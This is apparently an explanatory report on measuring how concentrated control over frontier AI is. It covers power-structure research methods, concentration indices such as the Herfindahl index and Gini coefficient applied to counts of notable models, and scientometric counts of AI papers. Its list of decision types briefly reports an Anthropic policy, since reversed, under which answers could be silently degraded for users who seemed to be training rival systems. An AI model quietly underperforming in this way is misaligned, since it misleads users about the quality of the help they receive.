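# Measuring how concentrated decisions over frontier AI development are

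## What is being measured, and why the answer is disputed

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI at or near the best capability available at a given time, the class of system behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An organisation that trains such systems is a frontier developer. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, refers to a handful of such laboratories in the United States and China. Many people make the stronger claim that a handful of individuals, mostly the heads of those laboratories, decide where the technology goes. This is a claim about concentration, meaning how unequally a defined set of holders shares a defined quantity. In principle someone could test it by counting, but those who make the claim and those who deny it often have different quantities in mind.

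### Who makes the claim and who denies it

Some of the most quoted complaints come from the heads of the companies concerned. In November 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026 he was saying that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". According to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026), Altman said on a podcast on 23 August 2026 that he worried a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say.

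The two men mean slightly different things. Amodei is describing the present, and he wants governments to regulate more. Altman is describing a possible future, and he thinks fear of AI could bring it about, because frightened people will trade away liberty for safety. Wheatley takes this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. The statements are also not strong evidence, because an executive who says that few people hold the power is both admitting that he is one of them and flattering himself. Some in Silicon Valley think Amodei overstates the risks to help Anthropic's business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei says his concerns are genuine.

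Critics outside the companies define the group of decision-makers differently. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, includes officials, complaining that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions in backroom meetings. But officials do not always want to make these decisions. In September 2026, David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, left it to developers to make sure that their technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

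Another view is that nobody is in control. In the usual version, which Rhodes (2026) rejects as a myth in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, laboratory heads say that only the government can slow them down, the government defers to the market, and both point to a race with China. This story is certainly convenient for everyone in it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give a more careful version in *Who Can Say No?*. They distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find that different groups hold each, with no structure connecting them. In their account, companies build and decide, and each can slow itself down but not the others. Outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, investors mostly reward speed, and governments regulate only inside their own borders.

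That last point can be true even if decisions are highly concentrated. Five chief executives might each have complete authority over their own company and still be unable to control the speed of the industry.

Someone can worry a lot about concentrated power and still doubt that most of it will end up with chief executives. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes through a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates, by the essay's own account, and they concern a far more extreme outcome than who approves a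 model release.

### Three quantities

Some of the disagreement eases when the claim is split into three questions: who does the research, who holds the resources (chips, money, data, skilled people), and who has the authority to decide.

Measuring the first falls to scientometrics, the quantitative study of science through publications, citations, authors and institutions. Its counts are easy to over-read. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Universities and public bodies therefore now build few notable models, but we can't tell from this figure whether a few firms or many built the rest. Ninety firms with one model each would produce the same percentage as one firm with ninety.

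*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) documents ties among about 9,700 organisations and other actors, from chip makers to data annotators. It describes production that has become more distributed, while resources and control sit at the top of the chain.

Authority is harder, because it comes in two forms. Formal authority is a right to decide that comes from a charter, contract, law or written policy. Effective authority is the ability to settle a decision in practice, with or without that right. Rosenbacke and colleagues are referring to this gap when they call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

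Different measures of concentration can give very different results for the same company. Suppose 400 researchers write a company's papers, and none of them contributes to more than a few. The company trains its models on chips that two cloud-computing firms own, and one founder holds 55% of the votes that elect the board. Control appears widely spread when measured by authorship, held by two outside firms when measured by chip ownership, and held by one person when measured by votes. Now suppose that the founder has not overruled the chief scientist in six years, and that everyone at the company knows no model is released without the chief scientist's agreement. The founder still has formal authority over releases, but the chief scientist has effective authority, at least until the two disagree.

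### The decisions at issue

Measuring authority also requires specifying which decisions it applies to. Authority over "the course of AI" is too vague to trace, but six kinds of decision cover most of what people argue about.

- Research direction: which problems and methods get people and chips, and who may work on them. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that private companies now settle which research paths are permissible. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently degrade answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems.
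- Large training runs: whether to commit the money and computing power for a new model. The sums tie later decisions down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them stretching years ahead.
- Release: whether a model goes out, when, to whom, and in what form. A developer can keep a model on its own servers or publish its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify it.
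- Safety thresholds: how much danger is too much, and which test results should hold a model back. Altman has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits, a line that Austin quotes with the comment that nobody elected him to make that choice. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that the leading companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves, which could turn some of these into joint decisions.
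- Access for governments: on what terms an army or agency may use a model, and what officials may inspect. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot".
- Pace: how fast capabilities should improve. Several laboratory heads called in September 2026 for a slower pace, which none of them can impose on the rest.

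The list simplifies how these decisions are made. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run or which incidents to class as minor, can make it all but inevitable. Someone who studies only the final approval may therefore identify a person who signed off on the release but had very little choice.

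### Three ways of finding who holds power

Social scientists had a version of this argument in the 1950s and 1960s about American cities and the United States as a whole, and the methods they debated are still standard.

The sociologist C. Wright Mills identified powerful people by the positions they held. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that the people at the top of corporations, government and the military dominated national politics. *Power elites after fifty years* (2009) summarises his view that a hidden system of influence negated many of the ideals of American democracy despite its parties and elections. Applied to AI, the same method would quickly produce a list of chief executives, directors and senior officials. But holding a post that gives someone the means to decide does not prove that they decided anything. Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*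 recounts a complaint by Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, that the elite theorists had not tested their claim on specific cases.

Dahl also worried that a believer in a ruling elite can defend the theory against any evidence. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, the believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those do not rule either, that others are behind them. This worry applies to AI too, where a believer might first say that chief executives rule, then their investors, then the chip makers, then the security services. The only way to avoid this is to say in advance which findings would count against the claim.

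Floyd Hunter, also a sociologist, studied power in Atlanta, where he had run the community council, by asking people who was powerful. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), he collected lists of local leaders, asked a panel of 14 well-informed people to pick the top ones, and conducted dozens of interviews. He found overlapping "cliques" of downtown landowners, developers, bankers and utility executives, and he doubted that power in a city of that size formed "a single pyramid". In a passage that Domhoff quotes, he claimed to have found a representative sample of the powerful, not all of them.

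Hunter's critics replied that he had measured reputation, which can be little more than gossip that everyone repeats. The remarks by Amodei and Altman are the same kind of evidence, from informants who are very well placed but far from neutral. But Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Floyd Hunter, and a Half-Century of Power Structure Research*, concludes that the political scientist Clarence Stone largely vindicated Hunter when he later went back to Atlanta and used quite different methods, including tracing decisions. Domhoff belongs to Hunter's camp and admits giving the story "a triumphal twist".

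For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl traced decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged the people who successfully initiated proposals to be the most influential. *The Faces of Power Revisited*, by Baldwin, reports that they were not the same people in each area. Something similar could be true of AI. A head of research might decide research direction, while a finance chief and two cloud firms decide on training runs and a ministry decides on its own access. A small group would then make each decision, but no one small group would make them all.

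Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz published the best-known objection in 1962. They argued that Dahl had looked at who wins when a proposal comes up but had ignored the power to keep proposals from coming up. If nobody at an AI company ever puts a slower training schedule before the board, the minutes will contain no dispute or veto, and a researcher who traces decisions will find nothing to trace. Bachrach and Baratz called such cases nondecisions.

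The idea is suggestive, but Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that it fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how a system works, and that ordinary decision analysis could supply everything it requires. The distinction matters here. An executive who quietly drops the slower schedule has exercised power. If nobody drafts that schedule because everyone assumes that rivals would race ahead, it is also never adopted, but no particular person blocked it. The first case supports the claim that a few people decide, while the second is closer to what people mean when they say that nobody is in control, yet the two can look identical from the outside.

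Baldwin thinks the critics treated Dahl unfairly, because success at initiating and vetoing proposals was only one of six measures of influence in Dahl's book, which also discussed nonissues. Access to records is a more practical difficulty. Domhoff reworked the New Haven study using Dahl's own interviews, new interviews, and documents Dahl had not been able to see. He concluded, contrary to Dahl, that a coalition built around landowners and urban growth had dominated the city. If a city government's papers could change the answer that much, the private papers of AI companies could too.

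Domhoff recommends using several indicators of power at once because, he argues, each has different weaknesses. His four indicators are who benefits, who sits in the key positions, who wins, and who has a reputation for power.

### The order of work

Measuring concentration in frontier AI takes several steps. The first is to define the holders, the boundary of the group and the index of concentration. The next steps are to count papers and authors, then map company ties and computing power. These steps rely largely on public data and cover the first two quantities, research and resources. Measuring authority requires reading the rules (charters, contracts, laws) and then tracing actual decisions. The order of these two steps matters most, because only someone who knows who had the right to decide can notice when somebody else did. A comparison with earlier scientific elites, such as nuclear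 physicists or climate researchers, comes after that, because it is fair only if it uses the same quantities for both groups. The last step is to interpret how concentration affects accountability, dissent and safety.

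## Choosing the unit, the boundary and the index

Anyone measuring concentration first has to choose what counts as a holder (the unit), which holders to include (the boundary), and which formula turns their shares into one number (the index). With much the same data, different choices can make frontier AI look like a field of ten equal organisations or of little more than two, so it is better to make them before seeing how they affect the result.

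One example can illustrate the choice of unit, boundary and index. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists how many notable AI models each organisation released in 2025, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models. OpenAI has 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. DeepSeek, LG AI Research and Tsinghua University have 4 each. Another five organisations have 3 each, two have 2 and five have 1. That makes 20 organisations and 90 credits, where a credit is one organisation's name on one model.

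Companies working without a university made 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models in the database for the year. Daly cites this industry share as more than 90%.

### The unit

A holder can be a person, a team, a company, a corporate group or a country. The complaint that "a few companies and a few people" decide involves two of these units, and each needs a separate answer.

Notable models look most concentrated when counted by country. The United States has 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Country is a reasonable unit for asking which governments could regulate the developers, but it treats separate developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as one holder.

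Corporate groups raise a similar problem. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models under Google, its parent. If the list showed DeepMind separately from the rest of Google, and each had six models, Alibaba would move up to second place. The group seems the right unit for asking who could cancel a training run, because a parent can usually overrule its laboratory, but it may well be the wrong unit for asking who picks the research methods.

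The example cannot be broken down by person, because there is no sensible way to divide a model among the hundreds of people who worked on it. Moving from companies to people requires an extra assumption, which is easier to state once there is an index.

### The index

The simplest index is the top-k share. Rank the holders by size, write S₁ for the largest share, S₂ for the next, and add up the first k:

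$$C_k = S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_k$$

The concentration ratio is the combined share of the k largest holders. The top four here hold (19 + 12 + 11 + 7)/90, or 54%. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) points out that the choice of k is arbitrary and that the result is the same whether ten or ten thousand others share the remainder. Here the top three hold 47% and the top five 60%, so a writer can choose k to get the figure they prefer.

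The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share. It squares each one and adds the squares:

$$HHI = \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^2$$

For the 20 organisations, the squared counts add up to 806, and dividing by 90² gives 0.0995. Adajar and colleagues find a good reason for the squaring in ecology, where Edward Simpson published the same formula in 1949 as a measure of diversity. If an organism is picked at random and put back before a second is picked, the sum of squared shares is the probability that both belong to the same species. Here it is the probability, about one in ten, that two credits picked the same way belong to the same organisation.

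The effective number turns this into something easier to picture:

$$N_e = \frac{1}{HHI}$$

The effective number of holders is the number of equal holders that would give the same concentration. In the example it is 10.05, so the 20 real organisations are about as concentrated as ten equal ones.

US antitrust officials also use the HHI but multiply it by 10,000, so the example would score 995. Their 1982 guidelines reserved close scrutiny for mergers in markets above 1,800. That threshold rests on a theory about prices, so it can't simply be applied to decisions about AI. In one standard model of competition between a few firms, a higher HHI goes with higher profit margins, though even there Adajar and colleagues call the link to market power equivocal. Nobody has a comparable model linking shares of AI models to control over decisions.

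Inequality among the holders is a different matter from how few there are. To draw a Lorenz curve, line the organisations up from smallest to largest and plot the share of models that the bottom 10%, 20% and so on hold together. In the example the bottom quarter of organisations have 5.6% of the credits and the bottom half have 20%. Equal holders would produce a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area A between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole triangle under the diagonal (B being the area under the curve):

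$$G = \frac{A}{A+B} = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

In the second form, x₁ is the smallest count and xₙ is the largest. The Gini measures how unequal the holders in the list are, and in the example it is 0.47.

Now add 80 organisations that train AI models but released no notable one in 2025. Nothing has changed at OpenAI or Google, and the HHI stays at exactly 0.0995. The Gini jumps to 0.89. Splitting the HHI into two parts shows why it does not move:

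$$HHI = \frac{1}{N} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

The first part of the HHI reflects how few organisations there are, and the second reflects how unequal they are. With 20 organisations the parts are 0.05 and 0.0495, so about half of the measured concentration comes from there being only 20. With 100 organisations they are 0.01 and 0.0895. The added organisations lower the first part and raise the second by the same amount, so the HHI does not change. The Gini measures only inequality. Adajar and colleagues note that it is zero both for an industry with one firm and for an industry with a thousand equal firms. The HHI or the effective number is therefore the better index for the claim that a few organisations decide, and a Gini means very little unless we know which organisations were counted.

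The effective number is not the only possible one, either. It belongs to a family with an adjustable weight α, the Hannah-Kay index:

$$N(\alpha) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Raising α gives large holders more weight. The example has 20 effective holders as α approaches 0, 13.7 as it approaches 1, 10.05 at α = 2 (the usual version) and 4.7 as α grows without limit, when only OpenAI's share matters. In practice, the choice of α may not affect trends much. Adajar and colleagues found that several concentration indices moved closely together in the American market for the cholesterol drug Lipitor as the drug lost patent protection. However, Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, argues that differences between HHI values do not accurately represent differences in concentration, and proposes a replacement.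 Saying that one field is more concentrated than another is therefore safer than saying it is twice as concentrated.

With the HHI in hand, the step from companies to people is short. Suppose that each company's share passes to the people who decide there, and write hᵢ for the HHI among the deciders inside company i. Then:

$$HHI_{people} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^2\,h_i$$

If one person decides everything in each organisation, every h is 1 and the effective number of people is also 10. If four people in each organisation share the decisions equally, the effective number is 40. The model count does not show which case is closer to the truth.

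Even this assumes that people can hold authority in fractions. If the founder has 55% of the votes and one other shareholder has the remaining 45%, the HHI is 0.505, or about two effective holders, yet the founder wins every majority vote. Voting-power indices address this problem, and network indices serve a related purpose for holders whose importance comes from their connections rather than their size.

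### The boundary

The list of notable models has a loose boundary. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a very high training cost, the best performance at some task of genuine interest, or comparable historical importance. Staff may add others at their discretion. A record-breaking weather model can therefore be notable, even though concerns about who controls frontier AI don't extend to weather forecasting.

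Epoch AI also has a narrower category called "frontier", which it defines inconsistently. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines it as the models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, while an Epoch AI downloads page uses the top five. Either cutoff could be defended, but two people who each count "Epoch's frontier models" may count different sets of models.

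A boundary based on capability comes closer to what "frontier" ought to mean. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives general capability scores to models released up to December 2025. Of the ten highest-scoring models, OpenAI made six, Google two, and Anthropic and xAI one each.

| Who is in the group | Holders | Top-four share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
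| Organisations with notable models, 2025 | 20 | 54% | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus 80 with none | 100 | 54% | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.89 |
| US organisations only | 8 | 83% | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.46 |
| Makers of the 20 most capable models | 7 | 80% | 0.24 | 4.3 | 0.39 |
| Makers of the 10 most capable models | 4 | 100% | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| Countries or territories with notable models | 7 | 97% | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.67 |

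Counting only US organisations raises OpenAI's share from 21% to 37%. This boundary suits a question about American law but is misleading for a global one, because it excludes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models appear among the 20 most capable.

Moving from all notable models to the ten most capable quadruples the HHI, but the Gini falls from 0.47 to 0.40. This is partly because the Gini cannot reach 1 in a short list. With four holders, its maximum is 0.75. *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* (Deltas, 2003) shows that the coefficient is biased downward in small groups and that this has often misled people about trends in industry concentration. The usual correction, multiplying by n/(n − 1), gives 0.49 and 0.53, so the apparent fall in inequality was an artefact of having fewer holders.

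The top-ten result is also fragile because the tenth and eleventh models are nearly tied. OpenAI's o3 scores 146.8 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.4, with error ranges that almost coincide. Swapping them would raise the effective number from 2.4 to 2.9. The decimal is therefore unreliable, but both versions support the weaker statement that the equivalent of about three developers made the most capable models of 2025.

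A more basic problem with every row of the table is that a count of models treats a small model and a flagship alike. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The capability list includes them separately, with scores of 150, 144 and 140, along with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all from the following four months. A developer who gives each update a new name therefore gets a larger share than one who saves up improvements for a single release. Epoch AI's notability rules reduce the problem by preferring the largest version in a family, but they still include other versions that are notable in their own right. Counting only each developer's best model removes the problem but creates another, because the four developers in the top ten then have equal shares and the effective number is exactly 4, however far apart their scores are.

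Weighting each model by the computing power that went into it would be better in principle, but the leading developers mostly do not disclose this, and the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Models* rates its "confident" figures as accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. Suppose two developers have equal "confident" estimates. If one estimate is three times too high and the other three times too low, the true split is 90 to 10, and the HHI is 0.82 instead of 0.50.

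### What any science looks like

Most sciences are very unequal, including sciences that nobody suspects of being under anyone's control. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how many entries individual chemists and physicists had in two reference works. He found that the number of authors with n publications falls off roughly with the square of n:

$$f(n) \approx \frac{f(1)}{n^2}$$

For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and 6 have four. About 60% of authors publish only one paper.

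*Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) re-examines Lotka's method. His exponents were 1.888 for 6,891 chemists and 2.021 for 1,325 physicists, both close to 2. But he used only the letters A and B of the chemists' index and credited only the senior author of a joint paper. He also left out everyone with more than 30 chemistry entries, although the biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346, and this removed about 17% of the chemists' work. Finally, he fitted a straight line to logarithms, a method that statisticians now consider unreliable. The cut-off is the worst of these faults here, because it excludes the people that a claim about a tiny elite describes.

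Later tests have found the same shape across fields, but its exact steepness varies. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, report that the inverse square holds for AI papers from 2008 to 2017. *From environmental awareness to ecological behavior* puts the exponent at 3.83 for research on a quite different subject, meaning that repeat authors are much rarer there.

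Derek de Solla Price proposed a bolder rule in 1963, that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. In a field of 10,000 people, 100 of them would write half of everything. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) notes that Price's rule follows from Lotka's, but this holds only if the top author has written about as many papers as there are one-paper authors in the whole field. Under Lotka's inverse-square law, half of the papers come from authors who have published more than the square root of the top author's total, and only under that condition do those authors number about √N. Lotka's chemists included 3,991 people with a single entry, while the top author, Abderhalden, had 346. With 346 as the maximum, the inverse-square law implies that between 200 and 300 chemists produced half the work, compared with the 83 predicted by Price's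 rule.

Real data depart from Price's law in the same direction. *Structural biases in digital health intervention and health equity research* covers 24,881 authors, of whom about 6% produced over half of the papers. Price's law predicts 158 people, or 0.6%. The field is concentrated, but its core is nearly ten times as large as the law implies. Price's law probably isn't a real regularity, so it is a poor basis for arguing that a handful of researchers must dominate AI.

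The usual explanation for why science is so unequal is cumulative advantage. Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman called it the Matthew effect, after the verse in which those who have receive more. A well-known scientist gets more credit for similar work, which brings grants and good students, which bring more papers. In Dutch science funding, winners just above the cut-off received more than twice as much money over the next eight years as applicants with nearly identical scores just below it. Price later showed that this kind of process, which no one has to plan or direct, can generate distributions like Lotka's.

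A field that followed the inverse-square law exactly, up to a maximum of 346 papers, would have a Gini of about 0.66. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected mathematics papers from March to August 2026 whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI, and found a Gini of 0.61 among the 744 universities involved. The makers of notable models have a Gini of 0.47, so by this measure they are less unequal than those universities. Yet it would be odd to conclude from the universities' higher Gini that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which leads the list with 35 papers, controls mathematics.

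Inequality alone is therefore not evidence of unusual control. The small number of developers in the example is stronger evidence, since only four made the ten most capable models, while hundreds of universities appear in the mathematics data. This concentration can still be harmful if it arose through cumulative advantage, because a company that owes its position to early luck can still use that position.

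### Errors to check for

Double counting is the easiest mistake to catch, because the totals don't match. The eight American organisations in the example have 52 credits, but Stanford HAI counts only 50 American models. Universities have nine credits, although only six models had an academic developer. Joint projects must have been counted more than once. Ahmad and colleagues seem to make the same kind of mistake when they report 31,803 scientists. The author lists of their papers add up to about that number, so they apparently counted each person once for every paper. Jin and colleagues avoid this in their country figures by giving each of a paper's m authors a credit of 1/m, and the same method could work for models with several developers.

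Lists can also leave out organisations. South Korea has five notable models, but LG, the only Korean organisation among the 20, has four, so at least one maker is missing. Adding ten organisations with one model each would raise the effective number from 10 to 12.3 and the Gini from 0.47 to 0.51. The omissions are unlikely to be random. Epoch AI tries to add prominent releases within days but can take months to add lesser ones, and Stanford HAI used a snapshot from 12 February 2026, so a recent year will tend to look more concentrated than it will once the missing models are added.

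A minimum size for inclusion also affects measured concentration. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, measured how citations are spread among Princeton's scientists. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.885 to 0.802 when they excluded everyone with fewer than 500 citations and subtracted 500 from each remaining scientist's count. The cutoff excluded more than half of the scientists, which matters when comparing the result with another university's.

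Pooling several years of data can make a former leader look like a current one. From 2014 to 2025, Google had 191 notable models, Meta 86, OpenAI 59 and Microsoft 42, but in 2025 Meta had only 3 and Microsoft was not in the top 20. The pooled list has an effective number of 8, lower than for 2025 alone, but it describes a period in which the leaders changed. Pooling can also raise measured inequality by itself, because regular contributors accumulate more than occasional ones. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the Gini for universities was between 0.29 and 0.47 in individual months and 0.61 for all six months together.

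Small counts push the HHI up. If 20 organisations all had the same chance of making each of 90 models, luck would still give some of them more than others, and the expected HHI would be 0.061 instead of 0.05. Hall (2005), in *Note on the Bias in the Herfindahl Based on Count Data*, offers a simple correction for this kind of bias. Simpson's original formula, which draws the second item without putting back the first, does the job here:

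$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{x_i\,(x_i-1)}{X\,(X-1)}$$

where X is the total. It lowers the example from 0.0995 to 0.0894 and raises the effective number from 10 to 11.2. Whether to use it depends on the question. As a plain description of what happened in 2025, 0.0995 needs no correction. As an estimate of how concentrated the ability to make such models was, it is too high.

The same distinction applies to confidence intervals, which published counts of this sort usually lack. If each of the 90 credits were an independent draw, the 95% range for the effective number would be roughly 8 to 16. The true uncertainty must be larger, because models come in families and one decision can produce three models. Stanford HAI's two charts of models by organisation, one for 2025 and one for 2014 to 2025 combined, cannot show an increase in concentration. Its statement that frontier systems are "increasingly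 concentrated among a small number of organizations" may be right, but showing this would require calculating the same index with the same boundary for each year separately and finding a change too large to be noise.

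## Counting papers, citations and authors

A year of research papers is a much larger sample than a year of models. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, while there were 95 notable models in 2025. Chance therefore affects paper counts far less, and most papers name their authors and the authors' employers. But a paper is counted only if its authors wanted to publish it and their employer let them, which is a serious problem when employers are competing to build the best model.

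### From a corpus to a share

Researchers must first choose a corpus, the collection of papers to count. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, which has no papers from Anthropic and omits work that companies publish only on their own websites. To include such work, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) had already added 82 OpenAI works by hand for *Who is leading in AI?*

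Scopus, another large database, has different gaps. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) selected ten leading conferences but had to replace NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, because their version of Scopus lacked it. Any corpus of conference papers also leaves out the technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA, which were not published at one. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review, includes many such reports, and papers appear there sooner.

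Counting papers by organization also requires deciding which names to merge. Google may appear as Google, Google DeepMind or Google Cloud. Gnewuch and Ruas merged these, while Cottier and colleagues kept DeepMind separate because it had long operated autonomously. Many papers have no usable affiliation. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the 2024 publications.

People are harder to identify than companies. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, checked 100 author records from a corpus of 7.2 million computer science papers and found 96% of them correct. That is accurate enough for broad trends, but the corpus has 5.3 million authors, so a 4% error rate would mean about 200,000 faulty records. The errors probably aren't spread evenly, because a record that merges several people with the same name looks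 like one very productive person and will tend to appear near the top of any ranking of authors.

The third choice is how to divide credit. Whole counting gives every institution on a paper a full credit. Fractional counting gives each institution its share of the authors:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{a_{ip}}{a_p}$$

Here P is the number of papers, aₚ is the number of authors on paper p, and aᵢₚ is how many of them work at institution i. Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities. Whole counting gave the universities 6,104 papers on generative AI and the companies 2,157. Fractional counting reduced these to 3,578 and 1,527, which raised the companies' share from 26% to 30%, because the universities had written more of their papers with outsiders.

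A third rule credits only the first author, who in much of computer science is the person who did most of the work. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) applied both this rule and an all-author count to 692 papers on bias in AI. In research on general fairness, Google has the largest share, 18.6%, when all authors count, but only 9.6% when just first authors count, behind Carnegie Mellon and Cornell. Across all the papers, the Gini coefficient for institutions is 0.59 when all authors count and 0.39 when only first authors do. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that leadership is more widely spread than participation.

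That conclusion doesn't follow, because the all-author figure covers 703 institutions and the first-author figure covers only the 369 that had a first author. If the other 334 are included with zero first-author papers each, the first-author Gini rises to about 0.68, and leadership looks more concentrated than participation.

Citations also take time to accumulate. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI conference papers most often cite work from two years earlier, so a ranking of recent papers can still change a lot. To treat old and new papers alike, Cottier and colleagues counted citations only in the year of publication and the three years after it, but this means the newest papers with a full count are three years old.

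### Industry's share of research

Universities produced 68.1% of the 2024 publications with a known affiliation, according to Stanford HAI, and government institutions produced 12.4%. Industry's share was 11.5% worldwide and about a quarter in the United States. Industry's share is lower in other corpora. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study by Färber and Tampakis with 72,000 purely academic papers, 3,800 joint ones and 1,500 from companies alone, which would put the company-only share at 2%.

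Stanford HAI's counts overstate how far industry's share of the most-cited AI papers has fallen. Of the 100 most-cited papers of each year, industry produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. The drop looks too big to be luck, but Stanford HAI counts papers that companies wrote with universities separately. Google had a part in seven of the top 100 papers for 2024, more than the whole industry category, and Microsoft had a part in five. The 2024 papers had also had at most two years to gather citations.

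Some of the decline is real, however. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and counts every paper with at least one industry author, including joint papers. By that measure too, industry's share has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Gnewuch and Ruas found that, in a corpus of 49,811 conference papers, the yearly share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

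The share of arXiv AI papers with at least one company author shows no clear decline. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to classify them by affiliation. More than a third of the 2025 papers remained unclassified. Among classified papers, the share fell from 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal then inspected 50 unclassified papers from each year and assumed the other unclassified papers followed the same proportions, which gave a share of 36% in both 2021 and 2025. Samples of 50 are too small to detect a change of a point or two, so the best reading is that industry's output grew about as fast as the total number of papers, which more than tripled.

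| Source | Papers counted | What makes a paper "industry" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 100 most-cited AI papers of the year | Company authors, joint papers excluded | 17% (2021), 19% (2022), 6% (2024) |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten AI conferences | Thanks a company for funding | 11% (2020), 9% (2022) |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | AI preprints on arXiv | Company authors only | 8.6% (2021), 9.1% (2025) |
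| Maganur and Kejriwal | AI preprints on arXiv | At least one company author | 38% (2021), 35% (2025) |

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether companies and universities write together as often as chance would predict. Their Normalized Collaboration Index divides the observed share of mixed papers by the share that would result if authors paired up at random. If a fraction p_A of authors are academic and p_I work in industry, a paper with k authors is mixed with probability

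$$P_{mixed}(k) = 1 - p_A^{\,k} - p_I^{\,k}$$

Their data imply that about 28% of authors work in industry. If authors teamed up at random, about four in five papers with five authors would have both industry and non-industry authors, but the real figure is closer to one in five. The index is between 0.23 and 0.37 in nearly every month, or between 0.33 and 0.47 if the unclassified papers are distributed among the categories.

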